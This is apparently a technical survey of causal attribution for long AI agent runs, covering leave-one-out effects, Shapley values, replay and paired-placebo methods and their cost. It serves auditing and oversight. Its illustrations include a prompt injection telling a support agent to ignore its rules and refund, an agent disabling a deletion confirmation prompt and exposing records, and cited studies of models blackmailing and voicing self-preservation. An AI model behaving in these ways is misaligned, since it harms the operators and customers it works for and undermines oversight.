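# Causal attribution over thousands of agent actions: approximation methods, their cost and their faithfulness

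## What it means to attribute an outcome to an agent's actions

Causal attribution for AI agents means working out which of an agent's actions caused a given result. An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal step by step. At each step it calls a tool, runs a command or sends a message, then reads what comes back before choosing again. Each call, command or message is an *action*. A *run*, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the full ordered record of the actions and the observations that followed them. The *outcome* is the result to be explained, expressed as a number. In a safety audit, this is usually 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not.

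Reading an agent's run is often not enough to find the cause of a failure. A conventional program tends to throw an error where it breaks, but an agent can fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes failures caused by an early bad decision whose consequences surface many steps later. Shah (2026) gives a small example in *Causal Agent Replay*. A customer-support agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent retrieves the order, decides on a refund, calls the tool that pays it out and closes with a courteous message. A reader could easily blame the tool call, which only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

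### Which input, or which action?

Papers on agent attribution use much the same vocabulary for two different questions: what earlier material led the agent to take a particular action, and which action changed the final outcome.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, study the question about inputs and explicitly contrast it with failure analysis. In their example, a user asks for an update on a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. Nothing fails, and the customer may even be pleased. The agent issues the refund because its memory holds records of earlier refunds that earned high scores. To find such material without using the outcome of the run, Qian and colleagues feed the history to the model piece by piece and record how much each new piece raises the log-probability of the action. They then test single sentences within the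 pieces that raise it sharply. They delete a sentence and measure how far the log-probability falls, then show the model that sentence alone and compare the log-probability with its value under the full context.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call a step in a failed run *decisive* if correcting the action at that step, then letting the rest of the run unfold from there, would have turned failure into success. When several steps qualify, they name the earliest, following the convention of an existing benchmark. They distinguish the decisive step from the step at which the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer, because the latter may only be a late consequence.

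In the hidden-instruction case, the question about inputs leads to a sentence in the customer's message, which an operator would fix by filtering messages. The question about outcomes leads to the decision to refund, which an operator would fix by requiring approval for refunds. An action may also have an obvious source in the history and make no difference to how the run ends. Liu and Li's (2026) survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, makes the same distinction: methods that follow information from its source into later decisions do not show whether the outcome would change, and the survey ranks them below methods that intervene and re-execute. Scoring the inputs to one action uses the model's probabilities for that action, but scoring actions against an outcome requires generating a new ending for every change, which takes a lot of computation in a long run.

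### The effect of removing one action

The simplest measure of an action's effect is the *leave-one-out effect*, which is the outcome of the actual run minus the outcome when only that action is removed or replaced. Liu and Li write it as $U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \to \varnothing])$, where $\tau$ is the run, $e_i$ the event and $\varnothing$ a neutral substitute. If harm is scored 1, an effect of 1 means the harm would not have occurred without this action.

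An auditor measures an action's effect by *replay*, which means restoring the run to an earlier state, changing or resampling something there, and letting the agent continue. Each sampled completion is a *continuation*. Because a language model samples its choices, two continuations from the same state can end differently, so the measured effect is a noisy average.

The idea is much older than agents. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, identifies it with the "but-for" test that courts use, under which A caused B if B would not have occurred without A. He repeats the standard counterexample, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern (2004) observe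 in *Responsibility and Blame* that no single vote makes the difference when a candidate wins 11–0, so the but-for test counts none of the votes as a cause. The test misses the causes in both examples because it removes only one at a time, and those that remain are enough to produce the outcome.

### Two actions, worked by hand

Getting past this requires changing more than one action at a time. A *coalition* is a subset of the actions kept as they were while the others are removed, replaced or redrawn. The *value function* $v(S)$ gives the expected outcome when only the actions in coalition $S$ are kept. An *evaluation* is one measurement of $v$ for one coalition, and the work a method requires is counted in evaluations.

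Suppose an agent switches off the prompt that asks for confirmation before a deletion (action A) and issues a delete command with the wrong path (action B). Files are lost only if the agent does both, because the prompt would have caught the wrong path if it had been left on. If removing an action means replacing it with a harmless step, then $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{A\}) = 0$, $v(\{B\}) = 0$ and $v(\{A,B\}) = 1$.

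The leave-one-out effect of A is $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\}) = 1$, and the effect of B is also 1, so the two sum to twice the harm that occurred. Both figures are correct, since repairing either action would have saved the files, but they cannot be shares of one loss. The overcount grows with the number of actions that are jointly required. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a group that produces a value of 1 only when every member takes part. Each member's marginal contribution is then 1, so the contributions sum to the number of members, while the value to be divided is still 1.

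The *Shapley value* is the usual way out. Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, glosses it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a run, the players are the actions. Put them in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the outcome changes when action *i* enters; the average of that change over all orders is the action's Shapley value. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give a formula for $n$ players which, with the coalitions sorted by their size $k$, reads

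$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \\ |S| = k}} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of a given size, so the formula first averages an action's contribution within each size and then averages over the $n$ sizes. For A in the deletion example there are two sizes. Added to nothing, A contributes $v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing) = 0$. Added to B, it contributes 1. The average is one half, B gets the other half, and the shares sum to the harm.

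Four properties single this formula out, in the sense that no other rule has them all:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole difference between keeping every action and keeping none.
- Symmetry: two actions that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: an action that changes nothing in any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two scores, say records leaked and money lost, then an action's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

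Some sources count three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives the list that Shapley introduced, in which the efficiency axiom also covers null players.

In the reverse case, either action alone is enough to cause the outcome. Suppose action A pastes a password into a public support ticket and action B commits the same password to a public code repository. Then $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and the other three coalitions all have the value 1. Both leave-one-out effects are zero, because removing one action still leaves the other to leak the password. An auditor who tested each action separately would conclude that neither caused the leak. The Shapley value again gives each action one half, because the first action in an ordering contributes 1, the second contributes 0, and each action comes first in one of the two orderings.

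| | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$, $v(\{A\})$, $v(\{B\})$, $v(\{A,B\})$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each action | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of leave-one-out effects | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each action | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The Shapley row is the same in both columns, so an auditor who sees a share of one half cannot tell whether fixing that action would have prevented the harm. The last row differs between the two cases. It gives the *interaction*, which is an effect that several actions have together but none has alone. For two actions it is $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$, which is positive when they need each other and negative when they duplicate each other. Halpern's modified definition of causation makes the same distinction. In his example, a forest burns after a lightning strike and an arsonist's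 match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either was enough, the pair is a cause and each is only part of one.

An action with a Shapley value of zero may still have affected the outcome. The null-player property guarantees that an action that never changes the outcome gets a value of zero, but the converse does not hold. Suppose a monitoring alarm is initially off, two actions each flip its switch, and harm occurs whenever the alarm ends up off. The harm then occurs if both actions are kept or both are removed, but not if only one is kept. Each action has a leave-one-out effect of 1, because removing it alone prevents the harm. Its Shapley value is zero, because it prevents the harm when added first and causes it when added second, and these effects cancel in the average.

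Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is easy to confuse with a Shapley value. It is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, while the Shapley value of each vote is 1/11. Degrees of responsibility need not sum to a fixed total (here they sum to 11/6). In the two-action examples, they are 1 each when both actions are needed and ½ each when either suffices.

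### A run of 2,000 actions

Two actions make only four coalitions, so an auditor can check them all. A larger example is an agent that a company has told to move its customer records to a new storage service. The agent takes 2,000 actions over several days, and when it finishes, anyone on the internet can read the records, so the outcome is 1. The auditor has the log but does not know which actions led to the leak. At action 310, the agent made a storage folder public to get a test working, and it never changed the setting back. At action 1,212, it wrote a transfer plan that named this folder as the destination, and at action 1,940 it ran the copy. The records would not have leaked if the agent had kept the folder private or chosen a different one. Nearly all of the other actions were file listings, retries and status messages that had no bearing on the leak.

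Computing leave-one-out effects for a run of 2,000 actions takes 2,001 evaluations, one for the full run and one for each missing action. Testing every pair takes another 1,999,000. Exact Shapley values take $2^{2000}$ evaluations, a number with 603 digits. At one evaluation a second, computing them would take 12 days for 20 actions and 34 years for 30, and replaying an agent takes far longer than a second.

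If nothing is known about the value function in advance, an exact answer requires measuring all $2^n$ coalitions. Every coalition enters the formula with a nonzero weight, half of them as $S$ and half as $S \cup \{i\}$, so leaving even one unmeasured could change the answer by any amount. Musco and Witter mention exceptions, such as linear models and decision trees, whose known structure allows a shortcut, but an agent run is not guaranteed to have such structure.

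Approximation is possible because most coalitions have very little weight. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) rewrite the formula as one weighted sum over all coalitions. In a run of 2,000 actions, the full coalition enters each action's value with weight 1/2,000, while a particular coalition of about a thousand actions has a weight below one part in $10^{600}$. No single coalition of that size matters, and a modest sample can represent the rest. Practical methods therefore measure a small share of the coalitions, or merge actions into groups so that there are fewer players. Some fit a *surrogate model*, which is trained on a limited number of evaluations to approximate the value function and is faster to compute. Others skip evaluations and use a language model to identify the cause from the log.

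Most of the sampling methods come from work on explaining single predictions. There, a model computes $y = f(x)$ from a fixed list of input features, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take values from a baseline input. Any feature can be replaced without changing the others. In a run, later actions depend on earlier ones, so if the auditor changes action 310, the 1,690 recorded actions after it may never happen. Changing an action can therefore change the list of players.

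*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares feature attribution on an ordinary classification task and on agent benchmarks. On the classification task, the attributions gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On the agent benchmarks, the same techniques could identify which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but did not reliably show which constraint the agent had violated in a particular failed run. This is evidence against applying feature explanations to agents unchanged, but not against Shapley values over actions, which Chaduvula and colleagues did not compute. Their features were qualities such as tool correctness and error recovery, as labelled by a language-model judge, and they did not replay any part of a run.

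### Three ways an attribution can be unfaithful

*Faithfulness* is how closely an attribution matches what would change if we intervened on the actions. A method can be unfaithful at three separate points, and doing well at one is no evidence that it does well at the others.

The most familiar is *estimation error*, the gap between an approximate attribution and its exact value under the chosen value function. Shah measured it on an artificial run with a known answer, in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both fail. Removing a step means redrawing it, and a redrawn step fails again with probability $q$. The exact shares must sum to $1 - q^2$, which Shah gives as 0.91, so $q$ is 0.3. The value function is then 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.3 with one and 1 with both, and each step's exact Shapley value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$. Shah's sampling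 estimator returned 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and close to zero for a third step that played no part. The leave-one-out effects would be 0.7 each, or 1.4 in total, so they still double count when redraws are random. The sampling estimator did well on three steps, but nobody has an exact value to compare its estimates against for 2,000 real actions.

*Counterfactual validity* is whether the value function describes situations the agent could really have met. Musco and Witter deliberately leave this question aside and take the value function as given, whatever baseline it uses, as does most of the literature on estimation. For an agent, the choice of baseline can decide the attribution. Li and colleagues list three replacements for a removed action: a random action, an action from a fixed reference policy, or a new draw from the agent's own policy. Suppose two mistakes cause harm only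 together, and an agent independently makes each one nine times out of ten. If it makes both in a run, redrawing from its own policy gives a total effect of 0.19 and a Shapley value of 0.095 for each mistake, since the agent would probably have repeated them. Replacing them with the actions of a careful reference agent gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. Redrawing measures whether this run was unlucky, so it gives little weight to mistakes the agent makes habitually.

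Keeping actions is also difficult, because a kept action may depend on dropped ones. A random coalition from the storage run may keep action 1,940, the copy, and drop the actions that created the files it copies. Shah replays kept actions unchanged, so a command may run in a state where it makes no sense. Li and colleagues keep an action only while the replayed state matches the recorded one, and otherwise let the agent choose again. This avoids such combinations and suits the small tabular environments they test, where a replay can return to the recorded path. But a language agent's state includes its whole message history, so after one word changes, the replay rarely returns to that path, and the agent chooses most later actions again, even those meant to be kept. Chockler and Halpern met the same problem in the bottle example, where one way of showing that Suzy's throw was critical requires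 Billy to miss, although his aim is assumed to be perfect. They consider ruling out such settings, which would lower Suzy's degree of responsibility from 1 to ½.

An exact attribution score from a sound value function may still not tell an auditor what they wanted to know. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) shows this for attributing an action to its inputs. When an airline's service agent cancels a reservation, an auditor who asks why the agent was allowed to cancel it should be pointed to the governing policy and the customer's confirmation, while one who asks where the agent got the reservation number should be pointed to the customer's first request. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 such queries on the premise that one action can have several correct attributions, depending on the query.

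Outcomes have the same ambiguity. An auditor who wants to know whether blocking one action would have stopped the leak needs that action's leave-one-out effect. An auditor who wants a list of everything that contributed is better served by Shapley values, though the alarm example shows that the list can omit contributors. Under the convention that Liao and colleagues follow, the decisive step is a single action, so in the storage run it would be action 310 and not action 1,212. When the password is leaked twice, no step qualifies, because no single correction prevents the leak.

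Causing a harm is also different from being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern describe ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The man with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. All ten have degree of blame 1/10, because blame depends on what each could have known before firing. Replaying an agent's run provides evidence about responsibility in this sense. Judging blame requires checking what was in the agent's context when it opened the folder at action 310, to see whether it had reason to expect a leak.

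## Restoring and replaying a run to measure a counterfactual

An auditor obtains leave-one-out effects and Shapley values alike by replaying the run, so any fault in the replay passes into both.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the auditor of the storage run wants to know whether the leak depended on action 310, which made the folder public. One evaluation goes like this:

1. Restore the files, databases, running processes and message history to their state just before action 310.
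2. Execute something else in its place and add the result to the agent's history.
3. Let the same agent continue, with the same model, tools and sampling settings, until it declares the job finished or reaches a step limit.
4. Score the outcome: 1 if outsiders can read the records at the end, 0 if they cannot.
5. Repeat from the restored state and average the scores.

The average is imprecise when there are few continuations. If the true rate is one half, the average's standard error is 0.22 with 5 continuations, 0.125 with 16 and 0.05 with 100.

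*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) runs this procedure in the simulated back office of an online shop. It restores a state by re-executing every earlier action from the start, and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte before changing anything. A program then compares the final refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails with the correct ones, so the score does not depend on a language model's judgement.

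Re-execution works there because the simulated shop is deterministic. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restarts the agent system and intercepts its calls to models and tools. If a call matches the recorded one, the method returns the recorded answer without making the call, and it abandons the replay at the first mismatch. From the intervention onwards, calls go to the live model and tools. The method needs no copy of the environment, but it restores only what passes through the intercepted calls.

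An operator can also save snapshots while the agent works. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why a snapshot has to cover both files and process memory. If the operator restores only the files, a running process still holds the contents of files that no longer exist, and if the operator restores only the process, it works on files that have changed since the snapshot.

### What it means to remove an action

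Step 2 doesn't specify what "something else" should be. Researchers define an absent action in at least four ways, some of which put the agent in situations it could never have encountered.

| Meaning of "absent" | At action 310 | Could the agent have met the resulting situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | The record skips from 309 to 311 | Often not, since later entries may depend on the missing one |
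| Replaced by a default | The agent lists a directory, or gets an error | Only if the default is something that happens in practice |
| Corrected | The agent keeps the folder private | Yes, if it could have chosen this with what it knew |
| Redrawn | The agent chooses again from the same state | Yes |

Deleting an action differs from redrawing it only when later material stays as recorded. If the auditor restores the state before action 310, leaves the action out and lets the agent continue, the agent chooses its next action again, which is a redraw. The conversation experiments in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) change one of the model's replies and then replay the user's later messages as recorded, so the user may be responding to text that is no longer in the conversation.

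Deleting an action from the agent's history while leaving its effects in place is no better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that real runs do not produce a corrected history while the action's effects remain in the world. If the history shows the folder as private but the folder is still public, the replay measures the effect of misinforming the agent. To measure the whole effect of action 310, the auditor has to start the replay before it and change the world as well as the history.

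A default can fail because the agent would never have produced it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested this on the written reasoning of models that blackmail someone in a test scenario. Sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect when the researchers wrote them by hand or copied them from another context. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. A shell command has the same effect whoever wrote it, so this warning applies mainly to replaced messages and plans, where an artificial default could hide a real cause. For commands, a sensible default is the "permission denied" error that an access control would have returned, because an agent can encounter that error in practice and the replay then shows what the control would have achieved.

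A step is decisive if correcting it would have prevented the failure, and *CausalFlow* (2026) tests for causes of failure in the same way. But a strong enough correction makes any action look decisive. If the agent had stopped work at action 5, nothing would have leaked, even though there was nothing wrong with action 5. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by allowing only one replacement tool call and discarding or shortening its free text, so that whoever proposes the call cannot use it to give the agent a plan.

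Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, go further and choose the alternative using only what came before the action. They show that a bad decision can look good if the alternative depends on the action it is compared with. They also use the measured effects to train agents.

A redraw always produces a continuation the agent could have taken, but it may not remove the choice being tested, because the agent may make the same choice again, either immediately or a little later. Macar and colleagues found that content they had removed from a model's reasoning often came back further on, so they counted how many redraws it took to keep it out. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four redraws and had little effect on the decision. Planning statements were harder to remove, and removing them had large effects. In the storage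 run, an agent that keeps the folder private at action 310 may still open it at action 325, when its test fails again. A single redraw then shows almost no effect, even though the leak could not have happened without the open folder. Averaging only the continuations in which the folder stays private would measure outcomes without the open folder, but those continuations may be unusual in other ways, for instance because the test happened to pass.

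### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, is built mainly on redraws. It treats a run as a structural causal model, which is a chain of variables in which each one depends on earlier ones and partly on chance. An auditor can intervene on any of them and let the rest follow. The tool offers five interventions:

- `do_resample` draws the action again from the same model in the same state.
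- `do_action` forces a particular action.
- `do_observation` replaces the result that a tool returned.
- `do_context` edits the history the agent sees.
- `do_policy` switches to a different model from that point on.

To attribute a failure, the tool keeps the recorded actions before action $k$, resamples action $k$ and runs the agent from there several times. It then compares the rate of bad outcomes in these runs with the recorded outcome and computes a confidence interval for the difference.

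The trouble is that redrawing an early action also redraws everything after it. Suppose that a fresh run of the storage agent leaks the records 1% of the time. Once the folder is public, the chance rises to 20%. Once the plan names that folder it is 97%, and after the copy it is 100%. No other action matters. The redraws would then give these results:

| Action redrawn | Leak rate afterwards | Shift from the recorded leak |
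|---|---|---|
| 1 to 310 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 311 to 1,212 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1,213 to 1,940 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1,941 to 2,000 | 1.00 | 0 |

Redrawing any of the first 310 actions gives the agent another chance to keep the folder private, so all of them have the same large measured effect, even though 309 of them did nothing.

Shah chooses the latest action whose confidence interval still excludes zero. He calls it the point of commitment, the last point at which deciding again could rescue the run. The rule works well when there is a single pivotal action, because redraws show an effect before that action and none after it.

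In the storage run, the action the rule selects depends on the number of continuations. The last action with any effect is 1,940, the copy, but reliably detecting its effect of 0.03 takes a few hundred continuations per action. With only 20, the rule will probably select an action later than 1,212, the expected choice, by chance. A 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero if at least four of the 20 continuations avoid the leak. The chance of that is about 0.3% for any one action between 1,213 and 1,940, but there are 728 such actions, so about two will pass by luck. The rule selects the later one, which is probably a file listing or a status message. It will not select action 310, the decisive step, with any number of continuations.

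Shah's tests could not have exposed this problem. He checked the tool on two artificial causal models with planted causes, each three steps long. In one, the middle step decides the outcome, and the rule identified it. The other is the run described earlier in which two steps must both fail. His Shapley estimates for it, 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, were close to the exact values. These tests can show only that the code computes correctly in simple cases. They are no evidence about long runs, real tools or a language model's choices.

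### The paired placebo

Comparing a replay with the recorded outcome is also unreliable because a run that failed once might have succeeded on a second try with no change. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each with the same configuration, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. They also reran 536 failed runs, and the same failure came back in only 68% of the attempts. Restoring the recorded actions up to the point of failure raised this to 81%, and the advantage was larger when there were more actions to restore.

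Some of the recoveries were not real repairs. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they could not extract the data. In a plain rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

Canale and Soulis remove such recoveries from the score with a *paired placebo*. They restore the run to the same step, execute the agent's original action, and let the agent continue just as it does after the replacement. The effect is the difference between the two success rates:

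$$\text{effect} = \frac{s(a') - s(a_t)}{k}$$

Here $a_t$ is the original action at step $t$, $a'$ is the replacement, and $s$ counts how many of the $k$ continuations after each action succeed. They run $k = 5$ continuations after each action. If $s$ counts harmful outcomes instead, a helpful replacement gives a negative number.

In one case, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email at step 43 was incomplete. All five continuations succeeded with a better email, compared with one of five with the original, so the effect is 80 percentage points. Another proposal changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of the five placebo continuations, which kept the original amount, did. The change therefore did harm, with an effect of −60 points. Comparing it only with the recorded failure would have suggested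 no effect.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the replacement, because the chance of recovery varies along a run. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that rarely recovered when they replayed the original action at the first irreversible step. The average success rate of those replays was 3.5%. When they replayed original actions at randomly chosen steps in the same runs, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

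A placebo also deals with the redrawing problem in Causal Agent Replay. Keeping action $t$ and letting the agent continue is the same experiment as redrawing action $t+1$. An auditor who has redrawn every action therefore already has a placebo for each, and can estimate each action's effect by subtracting neighbouring results. In one experiment, Macar and colleagues do this for sentences, measuring a sentence's effect as the change in the final decision rate once it has been written. In the storage run, the leak rate rises by 0.19 at action 310, by 0.77 at action 1,212 and by 0.03 at action 1,940, and stays level everywhere else.

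Those figures are exact, but estimates of them would be noisy. With 20 continuations per action, the estimated difference between two neighbouring actions that both have a true leak rate of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.13. Dozens of the 901 harmless actions between 310 and 1,212 would appear to raise the leak rate by at least as much as action 310 actually does.

Even a precise estimate of a step's effect does not identify where a failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or having it issue the right amount would repair the run, so both steps can receive full credit. This is an advantage for an auditor who wants to find every point at which someone could have prevented the harm.

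### Measuring the same effects twice

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested whether replay gives stable answers on real agent runs by measuring every effect twice. The runs come from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, in which a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose the actions. Zhang selected four turns from each of 43 runs, for a total of 172 turns. At each turn, Zhang replayed the original action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations for each, then repeated the process with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations (43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2). The effect of an action is the success rate after it minus the average success rate after the four alternatives.

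Zhang compared the full second set of measurements with the first set, using 1, 3, 8 or all 16 of the first set's continuations:

| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

The Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the effects, so a few large ones can dominate it, while the Spearman correlation compares only their order. More continuations made the sizes agree much better, but agreement on the order across all 172 turns improved little, probably because most effects were close to zero, where small random differences decide the order.

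Agreement was better within a run. Where neither set had a tie, the two sets ordered a pair of turns from the same run the same way in 103 of 150 cases. But only 3 of the 172 effects had confidence intervals that excluded zero, and the median interval was 0.589 wide. The intervals are conservative because they allow for errors in all five success rates at once. Still, 16 continuations per action were enough to find a few large effects but far too few to rule out effects from the other actions.

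Zhang also asked whether scores that take little compute can identify where an auditor should intervene. For each of 30 failed runs, Zhang used a score to pick one of the four turns, then used the first set of continuations to choose an alternative action at that turn and the second set to measure how well it did. When Zhang picked the turn where the model's own confidence in its action was lowest, the selected alternative succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than the original action at the same turn (interval 0.6 to 20.6).

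That result does not show that the confidence score found the right turn. When Zhang picked the turn at random but chose the alternative in the same way as before, the success rate was only 3.33 points lower than with the score, and the interval for that difference runs from −2.1 to 13.3. A second score, based on hindsight, gave the same two figures, largely because it picked the same turn in 23 of the 30 runs. The scores may well help, but much of the gain could come from trying four alternatives and keeping the best. An auditor who tests a suspected cause needs the same comparison with randomly chosen actions, since a successful repair at one action does not show that it mattered more than the others.

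### The cost for 2,000 actions

Redrawing action $k$ in a run of 2,000 means generating $2{,}001 - k$ new actions. One replay from every action therefore generates

$$2{,}000 + 1{,}999 + \dots + 1 = \frac{2{,}000 \times 2{,}001}{2} = 2{,}001{,}000$$

actions, about 1,000 times as many as the original run. If that run took three days, the replays would take more than eight years one after another, or about a month on 100 machines. That is with a single continuation per action. With 16, the total is 32 million actions.

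Zhang's 27,520 continuations took 638,891 model calls and 28 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, replaying the storage run once from every action would take about 88 hours, and replaying it 16 times from every action would take about 1,400 hours. These rough estimates are low because Zhang used a small model with short prompts, while an agent deep in a long job usually reads a long history before each action.

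Evaluating a coalition for a Shapley value requires executing more actions than most leave-one-out replays. A leave-one-out replay starts halfway through the run on average, but a random coalition usually drops one of the first few actions, so each continuation covers almost the whole run. Sixteen continuations execute about 32,000 actions. Shah's version makes no model calls for the kept actions, which saves about half the calls on average, but it still has to run the tools. Replaying 16 times from every action takes 32 million actions, which is enough for only about 1,000 coalition evaluations.

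Restoring the state takes up a small part of the time needed to measure a counterfactual. Dong and colleagues built a sandbox that saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, and it returns to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. They measured 425 milliseconds for an existing sandbox called E2B, and 14.2 seconds for copying the files back, restarting the agent's process and repeating its earlier actions. Even at 14.2 seconds, 2,000 restorations take about eight hours, although repeating earlier actions takes longer in a longer run. Snapshots help only if someone saved them during the original run, so an auditor with only the log must re-execute the earlier actions.

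Because generation takes the most compute, replaying fewer actions saves the most. Meng and colleagues found that replaying every decision took too much compute even in short question-answering tasks. They predict each action's effect, replay a random subset of the actions, and use the prediction errors on that subset to correct the predictions.

### What a replay cannot restore

Replaying the storage run on live systems could publish the customer records a second time. Replaying other runs could repeat refunds, emails or deletions, so a replay needs isolated copies of the systems or mock tools. Shah uses mock tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. A mock must also return responses to calls that the original run never made, and the continuation is only as realistic as those responses. An agent that detects the mock may also behave differently.

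Outside services can change on their own between a run and its replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia's interface originally returned a page, but during the replay it refused the request with a "too many requests" error. Their method guarantees a faithful replay up to the intervention only if the agent software is deterministic given the recorded answers and someone has reset, isolated or restored the relevant outside state. Liu and Li add that a text log is not enough for hidden state and irreversible operations, which call for environment snapshots and random seeds.

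If a snapshot is incomplete, copies restored from it can behave identically to each other but differently from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored states had the same digital fingerprints as the saved ones, and five restored copies of each state behaved identically. Yet they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not include the position in the random-number sequence that decided which tool calls would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

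Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every study to report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored continuations agree with reference ones. They found no such figure in the replay methods they reviewed. Shah's Causal Agent Replay is meant to report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but the paper gives no number. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment, the final grade never changed because the program retried each failed call until it worked. No one has yet measured whether small differences between restored and reference continuations would change a language model's decisions.

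How many replays count as faithful depends on what the auditor compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. They counted a replay as faithful only if the printed output, database changes and test results all matched. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Without these resets, most of the 26 additional runs had not matched because login tokens printed differently, and only four had known database differences.

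Login tokens can still matter later. For one run, both reconstructions passed every check, but when Liu and Lu added a few commands that logged out and tried an earlier token, the token still worked in only one of them. Long runs are also the most likely to fail strict checks. Of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions, only four passed with the declared settings, while 21 passed with the resets. An auditor who discards every imperfect replay could have no evidence about the longest runs.

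The model itself is another source of variation. Hosted models can give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding in the arithmetic depends on which other requests the server is processing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model and reproduced none of four answers, but they reproduced all 34 on a server they controlled. Estimating an average effect does not require exact repetition, only that continuations follow the same probabilities as the original agent's. Without exact repetition, though, the auditor cannot give both sides of a comparison the same random draws, which Meng and colleagues do to reduce noise, so the same precision takes more continuations.

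A change of model is worse, because running more continuations won't correct for it. Providers update and withdraw hosted models, and Canale and Soulis note that only open-weight models can be pinned to one version. If the provider has updated the storage agent's model since the leak, a replay from action 310 measures what a different agent would have done.

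## Monte Carlo permutation sampling

An action's Shapley value is an average over every order in which the actions could be added. A long run has too many orders to work through, so Monte Carlo permutation sampling estimates the value from a random sample of these orders, or permutations.

### From random orders to Shapley values

The auditor does the following:

1. Shuffle the actions into a random order.
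2. Measure the outcome with none of the actions kept.
3. Keep the first action in the shuffled order and measure again, then the first two, and so on until the coalition contains every action.
4. Credit each action with the change in the outcome when it joined.
5. Repeat with new orders, and average each action's credits.

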